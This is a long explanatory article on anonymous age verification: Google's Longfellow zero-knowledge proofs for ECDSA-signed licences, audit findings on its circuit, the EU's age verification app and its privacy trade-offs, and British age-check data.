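When Maria buys wine online, her phone sends the shop the list, the signature and the "over 18" record with its random number. The shop checks the signature, hashes the record and looks for the result in the list. Thanks to the random numbers, the other hashes tell the shop nothing. This form of selective disclosure hides even her birth date, since the state worked out the answer in advance. (A 17-year-old's licence therefore keeps saying "no" after his birthday until the state updates it.)

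The shop also sends a random number, or challenge, which the chip signs with its private key. This step, known as device binding, stops someone who copies the licence file from using it on another phone.

The shop doesn't learn Maria's name, but it receives a signature, a list of hashes and a public key that belong to her licence alone. If she uses the same licence on a dating site, the site receives the same three things. The two firms can then compare records and see that they have the same customer, and if the shop has her delivery address, the dating site can get it from the shop.

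Batch issuance prevents this comparison, but the state could still identify Maria if it kept copies of its signatures and a website shared one with it. According to the technical framework for the EU's digital identity wallet, quoted in *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), salted hashes (hashes with random numbers added) can't fully rule out such linking by the issuer, and zero-knowledge proofs are the only workable remedy.

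### Hiding the licence

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google described their remedy in *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024). ECDSA is a signature scheme that governments widely use for digital credentials. With their method, Maria's phone sends a proof that it has the list and the signature, without sending either.

The website knows the state's public key, the current time, its own challenge and the field it asked for. Everything else stays hidden. If M is the signed list, the circuit checks four things:

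1. **Signature:** The state's public key confirms a hidden signature on the hash of M.
2. **Age:** A hidden record reads "over 18: yes", and its hash appears in M.
3. **Validity:** The current time falls between the start and expiry dates in M.
4. **Device key:** M contains a public key that confirms a hidden signature on the website's challenge.

The first check prevents Maria from writing her own licence. The second ties her answer to that licence, and the third rejects an expired one. The fourth ensures that the proof is fresh and hides the chip's public key and signature, since either could identify the phone.

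The website sees a new random-looking file each time. Two websites can't match their files, and the state can't recognise its own signature in them, even if it has kept copies of everything. This makes Maria's visits harder to link than batch issuance does, and she needs only one licence.

Checking an ECDSA signature means doing arithmetic with points on a curve. Let e be the hash of the list, Q the state's public key and G a fixed public point. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The usual check divides by s to find a point R and compares its horizontal coordinate with r. Division is expensive in a circuit, so the phone supplies R as part of the hidden data and the circuit checks that

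e·G + r·Q = s·R.

This gives the same answer without the division.

ECDSA works with remainders after division by a 256-bit prime, whereas the hash function SHA-256 operates on individual bits. A single circuit would handle one of the two badly, so Frigo and shelat use two circuits with different kinds of arithmetic. The phone then has to show that both circuits used the same licence. It first commits to the values they share, which are the hash of M and the device key. Each value is then combined with a random number to produce a short code, and the codes from the two circuits must match. The phone can't prepare two different values with the same code because the random number is chosen only after it commits.

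### Checking a long sum without adding it up

The website does not have the licence, so it cannot repeat the circuit's arithmetic. Longfellow therefore uses the sumcheck protocol, which lets the website confirm the result of a very long sum with a few short tests.

Suppose a prover claims that f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy adds up to 9 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four results are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier can check it as follows:

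1. The prover adds up the results for both values of y and leaves x open, which gives 5x + 2.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for x, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 2 is 22. The prover must now show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 22.
4. The prover sends f(4, y) = 14y + 4. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 4 and 18, which add up to 22.
5. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, for which 14y + 4 is 144. It then works out f(4, 10) for itself and gets 4 + 20 + 120 = 144.

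This method saves the verifier no work when there are only two variables. With twenty variables, the sum has more than a million terms, but the verifier needs only twenty rounds and one calculation of its own.

A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a line other than 5x + 2, which gives 9. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim, which the verifier's own calculation at the end would expose. In real proofs, the verifier picks x from so many numbers that a cheating prover has practically no chance of getting one where the false and true values match.

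Frigo and shelat arrange their circuits in layers, so that each value is a sum of products of values in the layer below. One sumcheck turns a claim about the top layer, that every check passed, into a claim about the layer below. Repeating this layer by layer gives a claim about the bottom layer, which contains the licence.

### Keeping the licence secret

Sumcheck on its own isn't private. Messages such as 5x + 2 reveal something about the hidden numbers, and the verifier needs those numbers for its last calculation. Longfellow therefore adds a second protocol, Ligero. The phone commits to the licence and to random numbers, which it uses to disguise its sumcheck messages. It then uses Ligero to prove that the undisguised messages would pass the verifier's tests.

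Ligero puts the hidden numbers in the rows of a table and makes each row longer. Suppose a row contains the secret number 3. The phone puts a random number, say 8, after it, treats the two as points on a straight line, and continues the line to 13, 18, 23 and so on. It hashes each column of the extended part, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and sends the root.

The verifier then asks to see some randomly chosen columns. If it sees only the 18, it can't work out the 3, because a line through that point could have started at any number. But if the phone later replaced the 3 with a 4, it would need a different line, which could match the first in one place at most, so the verifier would almost certainly notice. In practice the rows are much longer and contain enough random numbers to keep the secret safe when the verifier opens many columns. The phone also sends random mixtures of the rows,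 which must match the opened columns.

Unlike Binance's system, Longfellow needs no trusted setup. It relies on SHA-256 for its security and replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the earlier messages.

### How fast is it?

According to eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a summary of the 2024 paper, the phone takes about 60 milliseconds to prove that it has one ECDSA signature and 1.2 seconds to produce the complete licence proof. Checking that proof takes about 0.7 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021. The proof is about 300 KB, compared with 64 bytes for the signature it replaces.

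A complete proof covers two signatures, the state's and the chip's, but they would account for only about a tenth of the 1.2 seconds. Hashing the licence inside the circuit probably takes most of the rest.

Later reports give shorter proving times. a16z crypto's *Privacy-preserving digital identity*, the abstract of a talk by shelat, gives less than 0.7 seconds for a complete proof on a phone. In March 2026, Frigo and colleagues reported that changes to the algorithms had made the scheme more than 20% faster. They measured 16.7 milliseconds to prove one signature and 26.5 to prove two, but they used a Mac with an M4 chip, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the scheme would run on an old phone.

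Maria waits about as long as she would for a slow web page to load. The time matters more to the website, because it has to check a proof for every visitor, and a busy site would need extra servers.

### Issuers don't have to change anything

Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials for decades, many of them more efficient than Longfellow. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of methods for identity wallets, divides the field into two approaches. The first replaces the issuer's signature with one suited to zero-knowledge proofs. The second, which Google uses, keeps the existing ECDSA signature and builds a general-purpose proof on top of it.

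BBS+ is the best-known example of the first approach. The issuer signs all the fields together so that the holder can later reveal some of them and prove that she has a valid signature on the rest. The signature never leaves the phone, and the proof needs no large circuit because the phone doesn't have to repeat any hashing of the licence.

But somebody has to issue BBS+ credentials first. Government bodies such as NIST in the United States and the BSI in Germany have not approved the algorithms that work best with zero-knowledge proofs, according to *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* by ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt website certificate service. ISRG adds that even with approval, replacing all existing licences and passports would take years, while laws already require websites to check ages.

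The other obstacle is that BBS+ requires a special type of curve, while the secure chips in today's phones essentially offer only ECDSA signatures on an ordinary curve, P-256. A chip limited to P-256 can't hold a BBS+ device key, so a thief could copy the credential to another phone. Frigo and colleagues argue that the need to bind credentials to devices and support existing systems rules out the BBS family.

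They have an interest in that conclusion, and half of it has since weakened. In July 2026, *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposed a format that ties a BBS credential to an ordinary P-256 device key. The phone proves that it has the private key without revealing the public key. This removes the need for new chips, but it adds a second proof and does nothing about the issuers.

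Crescent, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, also works with existing credentials. It does the heavy computing once for each credential, then takes only tens of milliseconds to make a fresh version of the result for each website. But it uses Groth16, the proof system Binance chose, which requires a trusted setup.

| | Longfellow | BBS+ | Crescent |
|---|---|---|---|
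| Works with existing licences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted setup | No | No | Yes |
| Protection against forged proofs rests on | A hash function | Elliptic curves | Elliptic curves |

The last row matters because a large quantum computer could break cryptography based on elliptic curves, but would have much more trouble with SHA-256. Frigo and colleagues say that the EU, Apple and Google would rather not introduce new schemes based on such curves. Longfellow doesn't solve this problem by itself, since ECDSA is also based on elliptic curves. Someone with a quantum computer could forge the state's signature on a licence, and a proof based on that licence would still be accepted. States will eventually have to switch to signatures that resist quantum computers. Longfellow can handle those too, but proving one such signature took 858 milliseconds on the same Mac, about fifty times as long as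 for ECDSA.

The European Commission's technical specification for age checks lists Google's scheme as an optional experimental feature and gives compatibility as an advantage. The issuer signs the same credential as before, and the phone can fall back on ordinary selective disclosure if a website doesn't accept the proof. This compatibility probably explains why Longfellow has reached ordinary phones better than any benchmark result does. A state can issue a licence without knowing about zero-knowledge proofs, and the holder can still use it anonymously without asking permission.

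### Bugs in the circuit

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits completed a review that took 4.6 person-weeks and found 13 issues. It rated two of them as high severity (*Google Longfellow*, 2025).

The first was that the library loads a circuit without verifying that it is the right one. A website that loaded a circuit with a missing check would accept false proofs. Google's *Reviews* (2025) replied that verifying the circuit is slow, so a website's software should do it once at startup instead of for every visitor. This is reasonable for speed, but it relies on each website's programmers to remember to include that step.

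The second was a real flaw in the circuit. The circuit compared a field in the licence with the one the website had asked for, but it took the number of characters to compare from the phone's hidden data, so a dishonest user could influence how much of the text it compared. Google changed the circuit to use the length that the website also has.

David Cook of ISRG found another serious flaw, which Google patched in October 2025. The circuit has a fixed amount of space for the list M, and a short list leaves some of it empty. The state's signature covers only the list. The phone told the circuit where to find each field, but the circuit didn't check that these positions were inside the signed list. A 15-year-old with a genuine licence and altered software could have put a false field in the empty space and produced a valid proof that he was an adult. The circuit now requires the unused space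 to contain only zeros and rejects positions beyond the signed part.

Frigo and colleagues write that the reviews raised no issues with the zero-knowledge scheme itself, which is true if the scheme means sumcheck and Ligero. A firm called Ligero also assembled four academics to examine the mathematics, and they produced two theorems that state its security more precisely. But the system, like Binance's first circuit, was missing a check on data hidden from outsiders, and that flaw could have let a 15-year-old pass a website's age check.

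By March 2026, ISRG had finished writing its own version of Longfellow from the published specification. Its version was "bit compatible" with Google's, so websites no longer depend on a single codebase. Writing a new version from a specification helps reveal what the specification leaves unclear, and ISRG had filed 42 issues by the time of an earlier IETF meeting. Frigo, shelat and two ISRG engineers presented the work in March to the research group that advises the IETF on cryptography, where the specification was still a draft.

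### Who uses it

Google announced in spring 2025 that it was adding zero-knowledge proofs to Google Wallet and named the dating app Bumble as a partner. Bumble planned to check users' ages with the proofs and verify their identities with ordinary digital IDs. For someone who did both, the proof would add little privacy, because Bumble would learn who she was from the ID. The proof is more useful on a website that has no other reason to collect its visitors' names.

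In June 2025, Google made the technology available to other apps and websites through Credential Manager, the Android tool that passes requests to a user's wallet. Charlet (2025) reported in *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* that visitors could already prove they were over 18. Google released the code on 3 July. In *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, Stapelberg (2025) invited EU countries to build it into their wallets. Two open-source wallet projects, wwWallet and Multipaz, have since adopted it.

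Sparkasse, a group of 343 German savings banks with more than 50 million customers, was to be the first large issuer in Europe. A bank has to check its customers' identities when they open an account, so it can confirm their ages without another check. In *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*, Stapelberg (2025) promised on 1 July 2025 that the service would be available "in the coming months".

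Almost a year later, Biometric Update's *Google expands Wallet with digital IDs and age credentials in EU* still described it in the future tense. Engadget's *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states* also reported in June 2026 that Sparkasse customers "will be able to" confirm their age this way. Getting banks, websites and customers to join was evidently harder than producing the proof.

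Google has meanwhile extended its own ID passes to more countries. To make a pass, the user photographs their passport's main page, holds the phone against the passport's chip and records a selfie video, according to Biometric Update's *Digital wallets move deeper into IDs, age verification as rollouts expand*. Google added Singapore, Brazil and Taiwan in spring 2026 and planned to add Estonia, Ireland, Spain, France and Italy that summer. The expansion lets more people hold a digital credential, but an ID pass is not in itself an anonymous proof of age.

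*Google Wallet Could Solve One Of The Biggest Problems With Age Verification* (Hawkins, July 2026) describes a "Proof of Age" option that had appeared in the Wallet app but didn't work yet. Google hasn't announced how many people have completed a zero-knowledge age check or how many websites accept one. The 50 million Sparkasse customers might one day have the credential, but they shouldn't be counted as users.

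The first version of the EU's identity wallet takes a simpler approach. According to the abstract of Anja Lehmann's talk at the PrivCrypt workshop, it relies on issuing ordinary ECDSA signatures in batches, although EU law calls for unlinkable authentication.

### Whom users and websites still have to trust

The website still has to trust the issuer to have signed the right birth date. It also sees the issuer's public key, which can narrow down who the visitor is. California's key shows only that the visitor has one of millions of Californian licences. If each of the 343 savings banks used its own key, a customer of a small rural bank would be in a much smaller group.

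Cancelling a licence is also harder when its serial number is hidden, because a website can't look the number up in a list of stolen licences. The simplest solution is to issue licences that expire soon and let the phone renew them, so the third check in the circuit stops a cancelled one within days or weeks.

Longfellow depends more heavily than an ordinary mobile licence on the phone's secure chip to protect the private key. Suppose someone extracts the key from one adult's phone and offers a service that produces age proofs for teenagers. With ordinary selective disclosure, a website would see the same public key ten thousand times and could block it. Longfellow makes all ten thousand proofs look unrelated, so the unlinkability that protects Maria also hides the cheating. Even a perfect chip can't prevent an adult from lending out an unlocked phone.

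Finally, Maria has to trust the wallet software. It can read her complete licence and identify the website requesting the proof, and a malicious wallet could record both and still produce a valid proof. Google has published the proof library, so experts can check that the proof reveals nothing. They can't check the rest of the Wallet app this way, because Google hasn't published its code. Hawkins also cautions that users must be willing to trust Google with their data. If a pass is made from a passport, they also rely on Google to check the document. Someone who doesn't want to rely on Google can use another wallet with the same library, provided that her issuer and the website support it.

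## The European Union's age verification app

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has included Longfellow in the design of a free app that lets people prove their age to a website. The Commission publishes technical specifications and sample code, together known as a blueprint, but doesn't run the app for the public. Member states use the blueprint to build national versions, either as separate apps or as part of their digital identity wallets.

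### From blueprint to national pilots

The first blueprint came out in July 2025. A second version let people enrol with a passport or identity card as well as a national electronic ID, according to the European Commission's *Commission releases enhanced second version age verification blueprint*. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first to adapt the app. Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions* reported that zero-knowledge proofs should follow by the end of 2025.

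On 15 April 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the app was "technically ready" and told online platforms that there were "no more excuses", according to Geo News' *EU says age-check app 'ready' in push to protect children online* (2026). However, only the template was ready, and each country still has to add the security and identity checks that a public app needs. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a list of the system's risks published in August, states that the sample code is not a production-ready service.

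In mid-November 2026, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* website still described the app as a pilot in seven countries, the first five plus Cyprus and Ireland. *How the EU's new age-verification app will keep children safe online* (Rai, 2026) reported that the Commission had expected the app to be available across the EU by the end of the year. Member states must also offer residents an identity wallet by then, but Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app but member states are wary* mentioned growing doubt that most of them would. In April, Germany had neither tested the age app nor announced plans to put it in its wallet, according to *An EU app could soon be checking your age* (Treppner, 2026).

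The national apps may also differ a good deal. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, wrote in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* (2026) that several governments don't intend to follow the Commission's specifications.

### From passport to proof

Suppose Elena, who lives in Spain, wants to visit a website for adults. If her country follows the blueprint, this is what happens:

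1. The app reads the chip in her passport, which carries her government's signature. She then records a selfie, and software compares her face with the passport photo and checks that it isn't looking at a picture or a mask.
2. An approved issuer checks that the app is genuine, works out from her birth date that she is an adult, and signs a batch of credentials. The Commission recommends 30 at a time, valid for at most three months. Each one contains "over 18: yes" but no name or birth date.
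3. The website asks for a proof. If Elena is using a laptop, the browser checks over Bluetooth that her phone is nearby. The app shows her which website is asking, and she approves with a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The app sends a zero-knowledge proof if the app and the browser support it. Otherwise it sends one of the 30 credentials and then deletes it.
5. The website looks up the issuer on a list of approved issuers that the Commission publishes. It uses a stored copy of the list and never contacts the issuer, so the issuer doesn't hear about the visit.

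According to the European Commission's *How It Works*, Elena could also enrol through a national electronic ID, a banking app that already has her identity on record, or a post office clerk.

If a website required a new check every day, 30 plain credentials would last a user a month, and she would then have to enrol again. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this because a phone can make any number of them from one credential.

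The first step has changed since April, when the developers, Scytáles of Sweden and T-Systems of Germany, demonstrated an app that compared the faces on the phone, without sending anything to an outside server, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* (2026). The European Commission now acknowledges that this method doesn't reach the level the system requires, "substantial", which is the middle of three EU levels of confidence in a person's identity. A country that accepts passports must obtain a face-matching service and connect it to the issuer, so Elena's picture will probably leave her phone.

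### What the Commission promised and what it specified

The European Commission's *Commission sets out common approach EU wide age verification technologies* says that the solution "guarantees full anonymity" and that the issuer doesn't learn the user's exact age. This overstates the privacy, because the issuer sees a user's identity data at enrolment, even if it deletes them a moment later. The system is designed to stop the issuer from learning where the user uses their credentials, a narrower promise but probably the one that matters most to the user.

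Zero-knowledge proofs arrived later than planned, and for a long time they were optional:

| Date | Zero-knowledge proofs in the EU app |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Expected by the end of the year |
| April 2026 | Ready to activate on Android, missing on the iPhone |
| Before August 2026 | Recommended for apps and websites |
| Since August 2026 | Mandatory, with plain credentials as a fallback |

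The older text of the European Commission's *Age Verification Profile* required issuers to support batch issuance ("SHALL") but only recommended that apps and websites support zero-knowledge proofs ("SHOULD"). Developers may ignore a recommendation in a technical specification if they have a good reason. A country could therefore comply fully with the specification without its app ever producing a zero-knowledge proof. The Commission also labelled the proof scheme experimental.

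Bednar (2026) wrote in *EU Age Control* in April that the Android version of the sample app included the proof library but never called it when someone proved their age. This is one blogger's reading of the code, but it fits the developers' description of the feature as ready to activate.

The August revision was a real improvement, but the "mandatory" zero-knowledge proofs have a fallback. According to the European Commission, an app must use the proofs wherever the device supports them, and websites must accept both the proofs and the fallback. The proofs also work only through a newer browser interface, the Digital Credentials API, so whether Elena gets one depends on her phone, app and browser, and on the website.

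The Commission has good reasons for keeping the fallback, which serves people with older phones and would keep age checks running if a flaw in Longfellow forced the proofs to be switched off. The revision also requires every website to confirm that a proof uses an approved circuit, a step Google had left to each website's programmers.

### How an issuer and a website can identify a user

The weakness of batch issuance is that the issuer could keep a list of the credentials it gave Elena. Suppose it does, and that a dating site and a gambling site both keep the credentials they receive:

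| Signature on the credential | Issuer's record | Website's record |
|---|---|---|
| 7F3A… | Elena | Dating site, user "moonlight82" |
| C91E… | Elena | Gambling site, user "luckyseven" |
| 40B2… | Pablo | (not used yet) |

If the two websites compare records, they see only two signatures that look unrelated. If either website shares its records with the issuer, the issuer can identify the account's owner. If both do, the issuer also learns that the person behind moonlight82 gambles.

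Deleting the signatures wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the sample credential in the Commission's profile also contains a random number, a hash and a device key that would work just as well.

The sample gives the time of signing to the second. If all 30 of Elena's credentials carried the same time, two websites could match them without the issuer's help. The specification therefore tells issuers to make the times less precise. If they were rounded to the day, Elena would share her signing time with everyone else who enrolled that day.

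Zero-knowledge proofs prevent this matching, as they do in Google Wallet, but the fallback depends on the issuer and the website behaving well.

The European Commission rates the remaining risk as low, arguing that the issuer would have to break the rules while under supervision and that a website would have to cooperate. The specification doesn't require issuers to keep permanent records of the credentials, but EDRi objects that it should forbid them from doing so. In its threat model, the Commission now tells operators to adopt a policy against keeping anything that could identify a single credential.

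The Commission is right that an issuer without records can't identify anyone, but it also mentions the possibility of a "compelled issuer". If a new law ordered issuers to keep lists, they could comply without breaking any rules, and the police could then ask a website for its half of the table. A dishonest website could also offer only the older interface, which can't carry zero-knowledge proofs, and collect plain credentials from all its visitors, few of whom would notice.

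Zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent the app itself from tracking users. The blueprint recommends that an issuer also provide the app, and the app necessarily knows which website is asking for proof of age. EDRi argues that this gives the issuer too much control. A government could build an app that produces perfect proofs and also reports every request.

The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel is among the system's academic critics, and 438 security and privacy researchers signed a joint statement on age checks. According to EDRi, they warn that if a central authority can technically connect the data, a breach, a subpoena or an abuse of power will expose people's private lives. The Commission replies that its code is open to public review. That helps only if national apps are open too, and EDRi reports that Denmark's contains proprietary code on the user's phone. EU law requires identity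 wallets to be open source, with exceptions for parts that don't run on the phone, but it doesn't require this of separate age apps.

### Flaws in the app around the proof

Security researchers Paul Moore and Olivier Blazy found flaws in the app, which the Commission had presented as ready. The flaws were in the software around the proof, not in the cryptography, so they did not let anyone forge an issuer's signature. EDRi described the demo's security problems as serious but basic.

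Flaws of this sort can still undo much of what the cryptography achieves. The European Commission says a tampered app could skip the PIN, leak the whole batch of credentials, or fail to delete used ones. In the last case, Elena might show the same credential to two websites, and they could match her visits.

In its August documents, the Commission treats the sample app as a starting point and lists protections for national operators to add, including software that detects tampering. It also reports that the app imposes a longer wait after each wrong PIN and that penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weak points, have confirmed this.

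Sample code can reasonably lack some protections. But the Commission had told platforms in April that they had no more excuses, which is hard to reconcile with an app that nobody was supposed to use unmodified. Each national version will also need its own review, because fixing the template doesn't fix the apps that countries have already built from it.

### Lending a credential

No age check can stop an adult from helping a child who is sitting next to them. The European Commission describes several ways a child can get around the check. An adult brother can approve the request on his sister's screen. A child who knows her mother's PIN can use her mother's phone. An adult can also enrol on the child's phone, which is more serious because it gives the child enough credentials to last three months without the adult's help.

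The Commission tries to prevent adults from running a business that sells age checks to teenagers. The Bluetooth check stops an adult in another city from approving requests, at least in browsers that support the newer interface. Issuers give credentials only to a genuine app on a real phone, so each paid enrolment serves only one teenager. The Commission also wants issuers to limit how many batches of credentials a person can get. With a limit of three phones per adult, a service with 10,000 teenage customers would need 3,334 adults, who would all have to enrol again every three months.

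These limits have gaps. An adult might go to several issuers, and the issuers could prevent this only by sharing records about their users. The Commission also counts on a batch running out after 30 checks, but only plain credentials run out this way. A teenager whose phone makes zero-knowledge proofs could reuse one credential without limit until it expired, unless the app counted the proofs.

The owner of an older phone without a secure chip may also be able to copy her credentials to another device. The specification requires phones that have such a chip to use it to protect the keys, but it doesn't require every phone to have one. The Commission thought it would be worse to exclude people whose phones lack the chip, given that the credentials soon expire and prove only an age.

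Unlinkability hides lending from websites, as it does in Google Wallet. Only the issuer could notice it, and the issuer sees enrolments but not how people use the credentials. It can still spot someone who enrols on a new phone every week. For that, it has to record that Elena received a batch, but not which credentials were in it, so it can limit batches without keeping a list that would identify her on a website.

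When reporters asked in April about children who get help from an "older sister", an EU official conceded the point but said the aim was to protect children from unintended exposure, "not policing the people", according to Geo News. This is a fair answer for pornography. Shops still ask for identification even though an older sister can buy wine for a 15-year-old. The answer is weaker for social media, because a 14-year-old doesn't open an account by accident and probably has friends who would help him get one.

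### Exclusion and later demands for identity

EDRi points out that the passport route shuts out people who have no identity document or suitable smartphone, or who do not want their faces scanned. The Commission replies that there are other ways to enrol and that every member state would have to offer at least one free method, so that nobody needs an existing digital ID.

This covers only part of the objection. Someone who dislikes face scans can go to a post office, but the clerk still has to establish who she is before giving her a code to load into the app. This option doesn't help a refugee without papers or a pensioner without a smartphone. The consequences would also grow under the Commission's proposed law on children's online safety, which would require social media firms to block existing accounts if they couldn't determine the holder's age. Some adults could lose accounts they had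 used for years.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's worry about issuers that cut people off also applies here. Because the credentials expire after three months, an issuer can exclude someone by refusing a renewal, without cancelling anything. The short validity limits fraud, but it sends people back to the issuer at least four times a year. The Commission intends to approve both public and private issuers, which would give a person an alternative if her country has more than one.

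EDRi also fears that governments will later demand more than proof of age. It reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to give their legal identity before using social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video-sharing platforms. Elena's age credential couldn't satisfy that demand, because it doesn't contain her name. But if she keeps it in a national identity wallet, the same app also holds a credential that does, and a website could ask for that one instead.

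The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) offers some legal protection against this. It argues that national laws may set a minimum age for a service but may not place additional duties on online platforms, and that platforms shouldn't use age checks to identify or track people. EU lawmakers can change these legal limits, and no proof system could stop them. Still, the Commission has said in advance that it considers such demands unlawful, and it can take member states to court.

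### What EU law accepts

EU rules differ in how much they say about zero-knowledge proofs:

| Rule | Status | Does it demand zero-knowledge proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | No |
| Recommendation 2026/1035 | Not binding | No, but it recommends them |
| Technical specification for the app | Revised in August 2026 | Yes, where the device supports them |
| EU Age Verification Scheme | The Commission is still writing it | Not yet settled |
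| KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Unclear |

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors. The Commission's guidelines on the act call for age verification on high-risk platforms, such as those for pornography and gambling. Their five criteria for judging a method are accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination, none of which requires a particular technique.

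A platform may therefore use another method, but it must prove that the method is as effective as the EU app or face sanctions, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *Europe rolls out online age verification app to protect young people* (Duffy, 2026). This makes the app a benchmark and gives platforms a reason to adopt it, since they then don't have to show that their own method is good enough. The Commission was already enforcing the act when it announced the app. In March 2026, it had accused four pornography sites of letting visitors in after a single click to confirm that they were over 18.

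The Recommendation of 29 April 2026 says age checks should by default give only a yes-or-no answer and should include safeguards against tracking, among them zero-knowledge proofs. It is addressed to member states but doesn't bind them. Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates consistent European approach to age verification* noted that they may use their own versions of the app, although the Commission wants them to start from the blueprint so that the versions work together.

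The Recommendation also set up the EU Age Verification Scheme, which will accredit national apps. It will have public lists of approved issuers and approved apps. Issuers will be able to check that an app is on the list before they give it credentials. The Commission will monitor the firms and public bodies on both lists and remove those that do not meet the scheme's requirements.

If the Commission removed an issuer whose signing key had been stolen, websites would reject the credentials of every honest customer along with the thief's. If it didn't, forged credentials could circulate for months, because the specification doesn't require a way to cancel them one by one.

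In August, the European Commission wrote that the scheme's details were still under development, so it isn't yet clear whether an app that offers only batch issuance could get onto the list. The revised specification suggests that it couldn't, but this will depend on the scheme's rules.

The KIDS Act would turn much of this into binding law. The Commission proposed it on 17 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to it. Children under 13 could not have social media accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts supervised by their parents, and those 15 and over could open their own. The act would also cover games, app stores and AI chatbots, and fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act* (2026).

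Platforms would have less choice of method than under the DSA. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026), they could enforce the age limits on accounts only with certified EU solutions that follow a "zero-knowledge principle", but could use other methods of an equivalent standard to meet the act's safety duties. National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (2026) describes the choice as the EU tool or an equivalent solution from a public authority. On either reading, a platform couldn't rely on a private firm's estimate of a new user's age from a selfie.

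A "zero-knowledge principle" does not necessarily require zero-knowledge proofs. Rai uses "zero-knowledge approach" for a system in which the platform receives a yes-or-no answer and each proof works only once. A plain credential from a batch fits that description, even though an issuer that kept records could recognise it. A strict demand for zero-knowledge proofs would also conflict with the Commission's own specification, which obliges websites to accept the plain fallback. Parliament and the governments could remove the ambiguity by requiring that an issuer and a website be unable to identify a user even if they combine all their information, a test that batch issuance would fail.

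## Age checks in Britain, France and Australia

Britain and Australia judge age checks mainly by their results and largely let websites choose the method. France also requires pornography sites to offer a check that hides the visitor's identity from the site and the site's identity from the checker. All three countries introduced these rules in 2025, before the EU's app was ready.

### Britain's "highly effective" standard

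Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites with pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a visitor is a child. The duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and on 25 July 2025 for sites and social networks that let users post it.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the act. Its *Age checks to protect children online* requires a method to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. A robust method works in everyday conditions as well as in a laboratory, and a reliable one gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence. Ofcom doesn't set a minimum score. It lists seven methods that can meet the standard and rejects others, such as ticking a box that says "I am over 18".

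Privacy is not one of the four criteria, so a site that has visitors photograph their passports can meet the standard just as well as one that receives only a yes or no from a bank. Websites must still obey data protection law, and Ofcom and the data protection regulator say that a site can't neglect one duty to meet the other.

### What British sites offered and visitors chose

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) used legally binding requests to collect data from 32 services, which completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. Nineteen of them were pornography services:

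| Method | What the check relies on | Pornography services offering it | Share of their completed checks, July to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software that guesses an age from a selfie | No more than 16 | 68% |
| Email-based estimation | Other services that know the address | 5 | 12% |
| Mobile network check | The phone company's records | 2 | 12% |
| Digital identity service | A reusable proof of age, often in an app | 12 | 2% |
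| Photo ID matching, credit card or bank check | A document and a selfie, a card only adults can hold, or the bank's records | Varies | About 6% together |

Of the seven methods, digital identity services are the closest to a wallet proof. Twelve services offered this option, but hardly anyone used it. Most of the 12 paid nothing for these checks, so price doesn't explain the low use. The median cost across all methods was about 6 pence per check. One provider dropped the option after a week because the process was long and visitors gave up.

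These shares depend partly on which methods the busiest sites offered. Figures from a provider that offered five methods but no face scans are a better test. Its visitors chose email for 55% of checks and the mobile network for 24%. Digital identity services, credit cards and banks together made up the remaining fifth or so.

Visitors still seem to have cared about privacy, avoiding methods tied to their name as long as the alternative was quick. In an Ofcom survey, people were more comfortable with age estimates based on a face or an email address than with methods that verify an age, and eight in ten disliked using a credit card. The 2% figure is a poor measure of demand for zero-knowledge proofs, since the category includes ordinary identity apps and few people had a suitable wallet in 2025.

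Many sites also needed no special cryptography to limit what they learned about visitors. Several pornography services received only a pass or fail from an outside firm, and two social networks analysed the user's face on the user's own device. A visitor checked by an outside firm has to trust it to delete the selfie. Among people who had given up online pornography over concerns about proving their age, 71% said they didn't trust such firms.

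This distrust can make the law less effective. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began, while some sites without checks gained visitors. Ofcom couldn't separate people who gave up pornography from those who hid their location with a VPN, or adults from children. It did find that 8% of children aged 8 to 14 visited a pornography site in a month. Half of them visited only sites with checks, and most visits lasted under ten seconds. The checks therefore seem to work on sites that have them, but a more private check might persuade more adults to keep using those sites.

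Social networks cited privacy to argue for a weaker check. Four of the nine that Ofcom studied relied on age inference, which estimates a user's age from their activity on the platform. Most of the four said that asking for identity documents would collect too much data from young users. That concern is fair, but inference requires the platform to analyse users' behaviour continuously, and a child can see harmful content before the software has estimated their age. Ofcom left inference off its list and told companies in *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* that it would not be good enough for Britain's planned social media ban.

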